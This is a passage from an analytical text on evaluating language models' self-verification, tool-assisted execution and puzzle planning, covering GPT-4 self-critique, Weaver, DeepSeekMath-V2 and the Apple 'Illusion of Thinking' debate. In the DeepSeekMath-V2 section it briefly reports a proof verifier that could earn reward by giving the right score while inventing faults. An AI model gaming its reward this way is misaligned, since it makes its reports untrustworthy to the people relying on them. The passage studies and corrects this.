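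Plain accuracy makes those verdicts look better than they were. GPT-4 judged 72.4% of the colourings correctly, but rejecting every one would have been right 76.4% of the time. In Mystery Blocksworld it rejected 100 of 103 correct plans and was still 79.6% accurate. Its balanced accuracy was 49% on the colourings and 51% in Mystery Blocksworld, about the same as guessing.

GPT-4 judged ordinary Blocksworld plans much better, accepting 85% of correct plans and rejecting 81% of wrong ones, and self-critique raised its score there from 40% to 55%. (The paper reports an overall accuracy of 71.8% for these verdicts, but its own error counts imply 82.4%.) Disguising the names left the logic of the problem unchanged, yet GPT-4 went from accepting most correct plans to rejecting nearly all of them, so its checking depended heavily on familiar words.

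The Game of 24 result is more puzzling, because GPT-4's verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 84%, which should have been good enough to improve on a score of 5%. But Stechly and colleagues measured those verdicts on 1,000 puzzles of all difficulties and ran the loop on the hardest 100. Error rates on easier questions may not predict how well a judge will do on hard ones. GPT-4's verdicts also did not always match its own arithmetic. When shown expressions that equaled 24, it calculated the right value for 81.6% of them but called only 79.1% correct.

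Kambhampati argues that we can't expect language models to check answers well just because checking can be easier than solving. That advantage applies to programs that work a problem out and guarantee the result. In his view, a language model retrieves something that resembles an answer, and it can retrieve a wrong verdict just as easily. The Mystery Blocksworld results fit this account, but the 15-point gain in ordinary Blocksworld fits it less well, unless GPT-4 had seen many similar plans.

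Every condition with a sound verifier beat the single answer, and on three tasks fresh attempts without feedback did about as well as detailed feedback. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from making enough guesses and having a reliable way to pick the right one. They discuss the exception, Blocksworld, only briefly. Naming the first error raised the score there from 60% to 87%, well above the 68% from 15 fresh answers. So a correct critique can help a good deal when the model can act on it. Fresh attempts still take less compute, because the prompt doesn't grow with every failure.

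These results depend on how GPT-4 checked the answers. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) has a model go through a plan one action at a time and check whether the current state allows each action. It presents this as a way to improve plans without an outside verifier, and attributes earlier failures mainly to models' poor ability to evaluate themselves. If self-critique fails, an evaluator should try a structured prompt like this before concluding that the model can't judge its own answers.

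### Combining many weak judges

Most questions people ask a language model have no sound verifier. Saad-Falcon and colleagues developed Weaver, a method that combines many unreliable verifiers instead. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question 100 times, then had 33 other models score every answer. Some were chat models asked for a verdict, and others were reward models, which are trained to score answers.

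The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them, but some verifiers were far better than others. One can learn how much weight to give each verifier from a large set of marked answers, but when only 1% of the questions had marked answers, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. Weaver estimates the weights mostly from how often the verifiers agree. It needs only a few marked questions, usually five to ten, to estimate what share of the answers is correct.

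Suppose a share π of the answers is correct, and each verifier accepts a share *T* of the correct answers and a share *F* of the wrong ones. If the verifiers' mistakes are independent, the covariance of two verifiers' verdicts (a measure of how much they agree beyond chance) is π(1 − π)(*T*₁ − *F*₁)(*T*₂ − *F*₂). Three verifiers give three such equations, enough to solve for *T* − *F* for each verifier.

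For example, suppose half the answers are correct, so π(1 − π) = 0.25. Suppose also that the covariance is 0.06 for the first and second verifiers, 0.03 for the first and third, and 0.02 for the second and third. Then (*T*₁ − *F*₁)² = (0.06 × 0.03)/(0.02 × 0.25) = 0.36, so *T* − *F* is 0.6 for the first verifier, if it does better than chance. The same calculation gives 0.4 for the second and 0.2 for the third. Weaver turns its verifiers' scores into yes-or-no votes, drops the least useful verifiers, and then does a similar calculation for all the rest at once.

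The table shows average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and general academic knowledge.

| How the answer is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Self-verification | 68.2% |
| Ten reward models, equal weights | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection (pass@100) | 91.9% |

(The paper prints an average of 66.9% for self-verification, but the four scores it gives average 68.2%.)

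Self-verification was no better than taking the first answer and worse than taking the most common one. The correct answers were usually among those Llama generated, though, since Weaver found most of them. Weaver used other models as judges, so its success isn't evidence about whether Llama can judge its own work, but it does show that the answers contained enough information for some judge to tell which were correct.

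Weaver's weak point is its assumption that the verifiers are independent. If many verifiers favour long, confident answers, they will agree because of that shared bias, and Weaver will treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy. They may also agree because they all detect that a question is hard. Saad-Falcon and colleagues explored fitting a separate model for each level of difficulty, which they measured by a question's ratio of correct to incorrect answers. An evaluator without marked answers would have to estimate that ratio.

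Weaver also performed less well on AIMO 2024, a harder competition test on which Llama produced very few correct answers. Running all the verifiers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single small model, with about 400 million parameters, to imitate the combined score. It kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy and used 99.97% less computation for checking.

### Models trained to check their own work

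Apart from OpenAI's in 2022, the models in these experiments had mostly not learned to judge their own answers. Developers have since made this a goal of training, particularly for mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer does not guarantee a valid argument.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same reply. The model tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. That verifier had special training, so the comparison does not show whether the model would have judged its proofs better in a new conversation.

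Shao and colleagues built the verifier first. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the verifier received a higher reward the closer its score was to theirs. But the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while reporting faults that didn't exist. So the researchers trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real, and made the verifier's reward depend on this too. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as judged by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before.

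They then trained the proof-writing model to assess its own proofs. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the quality of its self-assessment. A worthless proof earned nothing if the model rated it perfect, but could earn 0.24 if the model correctly rated it worthless. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earned the full 1. This rewarded the model for rating a bad proof accurately, but rewarded it more for fixing the proof.

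The researchers tested the result on 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The model made 32 separate attempts at each problem, with up to seven revisions per attempt, and chose the proof it had scored highest. The verifier scored the chosen proofs well above the average attempt, but the model had learned to imitate the verifier's judgements, so the two may make the same mistakes.

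The contest results are better evidence, because human experts marked the proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. It started with 64 proofs of each problem, checked each proof 64 times and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually found real faults in its own work.

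That suggests its checks could separate success from failure on these problems. There were only 24 problems, including those from the Chinese olympiad that Shao and colleagues also used, and the model made 4,096 checks per problem before its first revision. The result gives little evidence about how far to trust a single check.

Smaller models show the same change with training. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) found that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B accepted 93% of its correct answers to mathematics problems but also many of its wrong ones. Training that rewarded accurate self-checks made its judgements more accurate overall, though it accepted somewhat fewer of its correct answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that such training also makes small models better at checking other models' solutions, so they are not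 just learning to recognise their own habits.

Jiang and colleagues' conclusion still looks reasonable for models without such training, but it is not a permanent limit. They acknowledged that fine-tuning might change the result. *Mind the Gap* also observed the growth of the relative gap in base models, so it may not carry over to models that have learned to check themselves.

A sound verifier, meaning a program that never accepts a wrong answer, will help any generator that is sometimes right. That will stay true as models change, but the particular errors GPT-4 made in 2024 are much less likely to last. GPT-4 rejected nearly all correct graph colourings, while the untrained DeepSeek and Qwen models accepted too many wrong answers. Because models can err in opposite directions, the evaluator has to measure both error rates again for each new model, on that model's own answers.

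## Letting outside software carry out the solution

In the experiments on self-checking, a program judged the answers instead of the model. A program can also carry out a solution that the model has specified, which is called externalised execution. This tests whether a model that fails the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi has a sound method but makes mistakes while writing out the moves. The evaluator keeps the model and the puzzle the same, has software make the moves, and checks whether the failure disappears.

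If the model still fails when outside software carries out the solution, its method is probably wrong, though it may have a correct method that it can't write as a program. Giving a model a tool also usually changes more than whether the model or the software carries out the steps, so the evaluator has to choose the comparison carefully.

### How much the software does

The table runs from the least help to the most. In every condition, a separate program checks the final answer.

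| Condition | What the model does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Finds a method and writes every step | Nothing |
| Program written but not run | Writes a program and works out its output by itself | Nothing |
| Program run once | Writes a program | Carries out the steps |
| Program run with feedback | Writes a program, sees the result and revises | Carries out the steps and reports errors |
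| Solver | Describes the puzzle in a formal language | Finds the plan and carries it out |

The cleanest comparison is between a program the model traces itself and the same program run by software, because in both cases the model has to think of a method and write it as code. The evaluator can get both results from one reply by asking for a program and the list of moves it will produce, then running the program to get a second list to mark. If the program is correct but the model's list is wrong, that is direct evidence of an error in execution. Evaluators more often compare a solution written in text with the output of a program, but this also changes the form of the answer, and some models write code better or worse than prose.

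With feedback, the model is told when its program crashes or breaks a rule, and it can try again. Human programmers work this way too, so the condition is realistic, but the model may succeed by guessing repeatedly.

A solver takes over the planning as well. The model lists the pegs, the disks and the rules, and planning software searches for the moves. A correct answer shows that the model can translate the rules accurately. The model would get the same answer even if it couldn't work out the moves itself, so this condition no longer tests planning.

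An evaluator can easily end up testing a solver by accident, because a model with a Python interpreter can write its own. The model usually writes a breadth-first search, which tries every single move, then every sequence of two moves, and so on until it reaches the goal. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks has only 6,561 arrangements, so the search takes a fraction of a second. The textbook program contains a procedure for solving the puzzle, while a breadth-first search finds the solution without one. The evaluator therefore has to read the programs and count the searches separately.

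### The Apple puzzles

The best-known argument about execution and reasoning began in June 2025, when six researchers at Apple released *The Illusion of Thinking*. The paper used four puzzles of adjustable size: the Tower of Hanoi, Blocks World (a version of Blocksworld), Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides by sliding or jumping forward, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

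The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models were more accurate on medium puzzles, and accuracy fell to zero for both on large ones. The reasoning models' chains of thought got longer as the puzzles got larger, until accuracy was about to collapse, and then got shorter even though most of the token limit was unused.

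In a further test, the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, which for the Tower of Hanoi was a recursive algorithm in pseudocode. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Following a method should take less work than finding one, so the researchers concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps.

The Tower of Hanoi result fits that conclusion, but the result would be the same if the models already knew the recipe and gained nothing from reading it again. The researchers therefore point to Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle where their pseudocode did not help either. But that pseudocode was a backtracking search, in which the solver tries each legal move, continues until it gets stuck, and goes back. A model that follows it in writing has to work through the dead ends as well as the 15 moves that solve the puzzle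 with three checkers of each colour. This is much harder than executing a list of prescribed moves, so the Checker Jumping result doesn't settle the question.

### Long lists and an impossible puzzle

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, replied the same month. Its main objections were that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, that the lists of moves were too long to write, and that models could solve the Tower of Hanoi when asked for a program instead.

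The objection about River Crossing is correct. If the boat holds *k* people and *k* is less than four, the puzzle has a solution only for up to 2*k* − 1 pairs. *The Illusion of Thinking* used a three-person boat for larger groups, so the puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution, and every model scored zero on them. The revised version drops those cases and points out that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, where the solution takes 11 moves. The mistake doesn't explain those earlier failures.

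The objection that the list of moves is too long holds only for the largest towers. At about ten tokens per move, the list for 12 disks takes 40,950 tokens, which fits within the limit of 64,000, but the list for 13 takes 81,910. The original experiments went up to 20 disks, which require more than a million moves, and the revised version stops at 12. But the models were failing at eight or nine disks, where the list takes only about 2,550 or 5,110 tokens.

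In the first version, Lawsen put the limit at six or seven disks by assuming that models write out the whole list again at every step. In the second, Lawsen withdraws that assumption, corrects an error in the token count and concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen proposes instead that the models choose to stop early. The evidence is an output posted on Twitter, which includes a statement that the model would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

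Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also put the limit at 13 disks and say this matches the reported failures, which in fact began at seven or eight. They add that the chain of thought uses 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, but subtracting even 20,000 leaves room for the 12-disk list.

Lawsen later qualified the reply much further. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him as saying that he had intended "obvious satire" and realised he had "messed up" when he learned that reviewers regularly see serious submissions of about that quality. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he called his paper a joke filled with errors. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, used the admission to dismiss the reply altogether in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. That goes too far, because the six-pair puzzle is mathematically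 impossible and the Apple researchers changed their paper accordingly.

The test of programs gives weaker evidence. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens but gives no figures, and says in a footnote that there were too few trials for a firm result.

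Two later experiments tested the output limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, with each prompt starting from the last position reached, so no single reply had to be long. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks, with ten trials at each size. *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) gave four models a scratchpad, which let them spread an answer over up to five replies and leave themselves notes between replies. All 20 attempts at nine disks failed.

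An output limit therefore can't be the whole explanation at eight or nine disks. But a model that splits the list across 20 short replies still has to get all 255 moves right, and occasional slips would ruin its solution just as they would in one long reply.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tried having two copies of Gemini take turns. This did worse, with problems starting at only four disks. In most trials the pair made legal moves back and forth without reaching the goal. It seems more likely that they lost track of the plan than that they made mistakes while following it.

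The River Crossing results changed greatly once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a four-person boat. Adding pairs adds little difficulty with this boat, because a simple routine works for any number of them. Two pairs cross and one pair comes back, which moves one pair over per round trip and never separates an actor from their agent. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, which have no such routine. Gemini could evidently write nearly 200 correct moves in a row when each followed from a simple pattern, so the length of the move list cannot by itself explain the failures on Tower of Hanoi.

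### What small slips add up to

A model that is reliable on each move can still fail on a long puzzle. If it gets each move right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *m* moves right with probability *p*ᵐ. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes *m* = 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
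| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | practically 0% |

If a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, its score drops from 77% with eight disks to 2% with twelve, even though its accuracy per move is unchanged. A sharp fall in the score therefore does not by itself show that the model has reached the limit of some ability. Khan and colleagues rightly criticize the Apple researchers for not comparing their results with such a baseline.

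We can check a second prediction of this account against the published results. If every move carries the same risk of error, the first error should come equally early in any tower, except that a short list may end before one occurs. The 10- and 12-disk puzzles are especially good to compare because the shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the complete solution for 10. To move 12 disks to the goal, the player must first move 11 to the spare peg, which starts with moving 10 to the goal. The two lists are therefore identical for the first 1,023 moves.

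Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. An accuracy of 99.9% per move is clearly too high to fit these results, because at that rate the model would make an error in the first 50 moves only 5% of the time, and half of its attempts would reach about move 690.

No single per-move accuracy fits the results for 5, 10 and 12 disks. An accuracy of 99% fits the 10-disk result better, since the first error would then come at move 100 on average. A single early failure with 12 disks would also be unremarkable, because 40% of attempts would go wrong within 50 moves. But if the reported positions are averages over 25 attempts, an average below 50 would occur only about once in a thousand experiments. At 99% per move, Claude should also have solved the five-disk puzzle only 73% of the time, but its accuracy there was nearly perfect.

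Random sampling is not the main cause either. When the Apple researchers set DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, the model collapsed at eight disks. With normal sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

So the models seem to have made more errors per move on larger puzzles, even when the moves were the same. This may be because they stopped working the moves out. Lawsen cites readers who noticed that on large puzzles models go straight to the final list, which would also explain why the chains of thought got shorter. Lawrence Chan, a researcher quoted by The Decoder, regards this as a sensible response to thousands of error-prone steps. Khan and colleagues compare it to a person giving up on a hopeless task. But a model that had lost track of the solution and had nothing useful to write might also produce a short chain.

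A simple experiment could help explain the earlier difference. The evaluator asks for only the first 255 moves of the shortest solution for 8, 10 and 12 disks. The correct answer is the same 255 moves each time. If the model does equally well on all three, the prospect of a very long answer probably caused the earlier difference. If it still does worse with 12 disks, the stated size of the puzzle is affecting its performance in some other way.

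### What happened when software ran the program

Song and colleagues used the Apple puzzles to compare several of the conditions in one study. They tested DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen 3 with and without thinking, five times at each size. In one condition the model wrote code and traced it by itself, and in another a Python interpreter ran the code. The table gives the four models' combined successes on the Tower of Hanoi, out of 20.

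| Condition | 5 disks | 7 disks | 9 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Scratchpad | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Program traced by the model | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Program run by Python | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The nine-disk result is the strongest evidence in the dispute that execution was the problem. The list of moves fits within every model's output limit, including DeepSeek-V3's 8,000 tokens. Writing code made no difference when the model had to trace it, but success rose from 0 out of 20 to 20 out of 20 when Python ran the code. The prompts for the two code conditions were not identical, so this is not quite a test of the same program run both ways, but the difference in success is so large that this hardly matters.

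Results on the other puzzles are harder to interpret. On Checker Jumping, every attempt failed in every condition, including all 120 with Python. This could mean that the models could not write a working program, and that execution was not what limited them. But the test may also be faulty, because a simple search solves the smallest of these puzzles immediately. The evaluator should run a known working program through the same system and confirm that it is scored as a success.

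With Python, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on River Crossing four times out of five at every size from 3 to 13 pairs. Song and colleagues state that they kept the original boat sizes. With those boats, the puzzle has no solution for 7, 9, 11 or 13 pairs. Either the boats were larger or the checker accepted invalid answers, so the result is unusable until someone finds out which.

On Blocks World with Python, each model's number of successes was the same at all six sizes. Each program probably worked at every size or at none. If so, the 30 results for each model come from only five programs, and the evaluator should calculate the margin of error using a sample size of five.

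The Blocks World results also show that giving a model a tool can lower its score. DeepSeek-V3 solved the three-block puzzle four times out of five in text but only once with Python, and Qwen 3 without thinking fell from five successes to two. Programming is an auxiliary factor, since a model that can move three blocks correctly may still write a faulty program. Failure with the tool is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a method for solving the puzzle, unless it also fails in text.

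Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning models consistently outperform ordinary ones when both have tools. But with Python, all four models scored perfectly on the Tower of Hanoi and zero on Checker Jumping. Without the doubtful River Crossing scores, only Blocks World supports the conclusion. There, the two reasoning models always succeeded with Python and the other two mostly failed.

Khan and colleagues studied feedback in a few conversations with OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4o about the River Crossing puzzle. Without tools, o4-mini failed on every nontrivial case and sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, both models solved the puzzle for up to five pairs, usually by breadth-first search. With 20 pairs and a four-person boat, GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty rule, ran it and presented the invalid result. o4-mini's first plan was also faulty,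 but it simulated the plan, found that it failed and switched to one that keeps each pair together, which worked.

From this, Khan and colleagues argue that models without tools fail at execution, not reasoning. They call the difference between what a model can do in text and what it can do with tools an "agentic gap". Their examples don't quite support this argument. In the small puzzles, the search found the plan. In the large one, o4-mini began with a bad plan, and feedback helped it find a good one. That ability is useful, but the model's initial planning still failed, whereas in the Tower of Hanoi results the method was sound from the start.

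### What else changes when a model gets a tool

The Apple researchers justify leaving tools out by comparing themselves to a teacher who sets an integration problem. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands integration, so a student who uses software has missed the point. The researchers add that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, which is a serious problem for a standard programming exercise like the Tower of Hanoi. A perfect score with Python shows that a model can recall the algorithm and write it correctly, but not that it could have worked the algorithm out.

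The remedy is to change the rules so that the familiar program fails. An evaluator could invent an arbitrary rule, such as that the third-smallest disk may never rest on the middle peg, which the textbook program breaks as soon as there are four disks. Renaming the disks and pegs is not enough, because the same program still works. Well-known variants, such as allowing moves only between neighbouring pegs, are in the textbooks too.

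The puzzle still has a solution. With four or more disks, the largest can no longer go straight to the goal, because all the others would have to be on the middle peg. It has to stop at the middle peg on the way, so the smaller disks must move to the goal, back to the start and to the goal again. If L(*n*) is the number of moves, then L(3) = 7 and L(*n*) = 3L(*n* − 1) + 2, which gives 23 moves for four disks, 71 for five and 215 for six. The six-disk version takes slightly fewer moves than the ordinary eight-disk puzzle, so a model that solves the ordinary puzzle with Python but fails on this one was probably relying on recall.

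A search program would solve the new version as easily as the old one, which is another reason to read what the model writes. The evaluator should also run such a search before the test. It would have identified the impossible River Crossing puzzles in a few seconds.

Tools can also make a test too easy. When every model scores 20 out of 20, the test shows that execution had been the obstacle but can't show which model plans better. A pilot that tries several rule changes can find versions that only some programs solve. The same problem affects comparisons between generation and verification. A verifier with Python can replay a list of moves and be right every time, so if only one of the tests allows Python, the difference between the scores mostly reflects the tool.

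Feedback gives the model more attempts, which can raise its success rate even if it gets no better at programming. For example, a model that writes a correct program 30% of the time will succeed 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the time if it can make five independent attempts and learns after each whether it has succeeded. The text-only condition therefore needs the same number of attempts and the same error messages. As in tests of self-critique, fresh attempts without detailed feedback are a useful further control.

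A model may reason differently when a tool is available. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that tools raised final accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points, while the models' written reasoning became shallower. The more often a model called a tool, the less coherent its reasoning was. So a higher score with tools does not mean that the model reasoned as before and only made fewer mistakes in carrying out the solution.

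The improvement may not come from the tool's output. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models that could call image tools while answering questions about pictures. Many calls had no effect on the answer because the model did not use what the tool returned, and a minority of the attempts accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. A model can ignore the output whenever it reads it and then writes its own answer, but not when the output counts directly as the answer, as it can in the Tower of Hanoi. A sham tool is a good control. The model gets the same prompt and writes the same kind of program, but the interpreter returns nothing, so any remaining improvement must come from the prompt or from writing the code.

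A program for 15 disks takes a few thousand tokens, while the list of moves takes more than 300,000. Giving both conditions the same token limit is fair only if the full list fits within it, so the evaluator should keep to puzzle sizes where it fits and report how many tokens each condition used. If the test compares two models, both need the same tools. Song and colleagues gave their reasoning and ordinary models the same tools, so their Blocks World result is evidence about the models and not just about Python.

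The right puzzle sizes also change with each generation of models. The experiments in the Apple dispute used models from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones can solve larger towers. If a current model writes all 255 moves correctly, the software has no failure to fix, and the evaluator has to start from a larger or more unusual puzzle. The evaluator should also check that the model can't run code in the text-only condition. As Chan points out in the remarks quoted by The Decoder, ordinary chat applications already come with a code interpreter, and a model that uses it unnoticed will appear to have no trouble with execution.

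## Supplying the plan or tracking the state for the model

When software runs a model's program, it records the position of every disk, applies the rules and keeps track of the current step. A higher score shows that at least one of these tasks was the obstacle, but not which one. Finer controls have the software do only one of these tasks and leave the rest to the model.

The evaluator can supply the plan, so that the model only has to carry it out. Alternatively, software can track the state, meaning the current position of all the pieces. It applies each move the model picks and shows the model the result. The model may still pick an illegal move. In a move-checked condition, software also rejects illegal moves or lists the legal ones, so the test measures only whether the model's moves bring it closer to the goal.

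| Condition | What the model still does | Failure the condition can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Plans, tracks the state and keeps to the rules | Any of these, without showing which |
| Plan supplied | Tracks the state and applies each step | Errors in execution |
| State supplied | Chooses the next move | Illegal or unhelpful moves, even with the true position in view |
| State supplied and moves checked | Chooses among legal moves | Legal moves that don't lead to the goal |

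The supplied plan should leave the model as little as possible to work out. For the Tower of Hanoi, the recursive recipe is a poor choice because the model has to keep track of which of many nested towers it is moving. Two simpler rules produce the same moves. On odd-numbered moves, the model moves the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cycle. With eight disks, that cycle runs from the start peg to the spare peg, then to the goal peg, then back to the start. On even-numbered moves, the model makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

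### How long a model can follow a plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reduced execution to keeping a running total. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers, added them to the total and reported the result. The words served as the plan and the dictionary as the knowledge, so the model did not have to supply either.

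The researchers measured step accuracy, which counts an update as correct if it follows from the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong. They also measured task accuracy, the share of runs with no mistake so far. The horizon length is the first step at which task accuracy drops below a chosen level, usually 50%. If every step succeeds with the same probability *p* and the model never corrects itself, the horizon is about ln(0.5)/ln(*p*). That is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point in step accuracy can make the horizon about ten times longer.

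The first experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They received one word per turn and answered without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet the task accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant step accuracy of about 95.5%, task accuracy would fall to 50% after 15 turns. Since the model's first step was almost always right, it must have become less accurate as it went on.

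As a run continues, the conversation gets longer and accumulates the model's own mistakes. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the history with one that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models did worse than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect with a correct history, but they too got worse as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect of past errors self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because a model trained to continue text will tend to continue a text full of errors with more errors.

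Enabling thinking removed the effect of earlier errors in Qwen3 models, which were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. This may be because the models' training rewards correct answers, or because the software deletes earlier chains of thought and they work out each turn afresh.

Self-conditioning doesn't easily explain why Claude's first error on the Tower of Hanoi came earlier with 12 disks than with ten. Before its first error, the model has no mistakes in its list of moves to imitate, although there may be some in its chain of thought. Self-conditioning matters for any test that continues after an error, so the evaluator can correct the running total after each turn and see whether later steps improve.

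Thinking also let models complete far more steps in one reply. Sinha and colleagues put all the words in a single turn and searched for the longest list each model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not total more than six words. With thinking, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step were equally reliable and any error made the total wrong, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,750 steps and Gemini one in 540.

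Those rates are only a rough guide, because a model can add numbers in any order and check its subtotals. The researchers repeated the test with 2×2 matrix multiplication, where the order matters. No model could multiply even two matrices without a chain of thought. As with addition, a chain of thought helped a great deal.

Sinha and colleagues argue that the models in the Tower of Hanoi dispute also failed at execution, because they followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong. Their experiment shows that poor execution alone can ruin a long task. But they gave their models the plan, while the models in the dispute had to come up with one, so the experiment can't rule out that those models failed at planning.

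Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, supplied a different kind of plan, a finite-state machine. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and a table of rules gives the next state for each combination of current state and action. They named the states and actions with unrelated words, so a rule might lead from "cat" to "desk" on the action "red". The model received every rule and had to report the new state after each action. With four states and five actions, the best of the Qwen models, with 235 billion parameters, had a task accuracy of only about 50%.

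Samiei and colleagues then compared two machines with 80 rules each. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100% after 50 steps on the machine with 40 states and two actions, but only about 50% on the one with two states and 40 actions. They suspect that the model had trouble finding the right rule among 40 similar ones for the same state. If the prompt listed the rules state by state, shuffling them would test this, because the 40-state machine should then lose its advantage.

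The 50% is hard to interpret because the paper describes task accuracy in two ways. If accuracy means reporting the correct state on a given turn, a model that guessed between the two possible states would score 50%. If it means having made no mistake so far, 50% after 50 steps implies an accuracy of about 98.6% per step. An evaluator should state which measure a score uses and what score guessing would get.

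When the model had to apply two actions in one turn, accuracy fell sharply even on the small machine. Reasoning first restored much of it, because the model could write down the state between the two actions. A test that supplies the plan but allows no chain of thought therefore mostly measures how much a model can do in one pass, and is a poor guide to how well a reasoning model executes a plan. The paper's introduction gives a more pessimistic view of reasoning than this experiment supports.

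### Sliding tiles on a board that software keeps

In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) used the 8-puzzle, a 3×3 frame with eight numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides neighbouring tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. The puzzle has 181,440 solvable positions, and the hardest takes 31 moves. They tested four models on 50 random boards, ten at each of five difficulty levels, and didn't let the models run code.

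GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% of the boards when the prompt included worked examples of a search that scores each move by how far the tiles are from their places. It solved 22% with ordinary worked examples and 8% with the rules alone. GPT-5-mini also solved 8% with the rules alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one board, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none. Gemini and Llama failed mostly by making illegal moves, which is consistent with losing track of the board.

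The researchers then gave each model up to three more attempts at the boards it had failed, starting from the last valid position. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose from 30% to 68% when the prompt also explained the previous failure and gave the length of the shortest solution. Gemini and GPT-5-mini reached 18% without these hints. Restarting from a valid position supplies part of the state, so losing track of the board had probably kept these models from solving some boards. The extra attempts would have helped anyway, though.

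In the last experiment, software tracked the board. On each turn, the model saw the current position, the legal moves and the move it had just made, and chose one move. The software applied the move and prompted the model again, up to 50 times, but ended the run if a position repeated. No model solved any board. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, Gemini in 92% of runs and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually reached the 50-move limit.

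These models did no better when they could always see the board and choose from a list of legal moves, which suggests that they were choosing poor moves. A model that had a sound plan and only lost track of the board should have done much better, so the result is evidence that execution was not the only obstacle.

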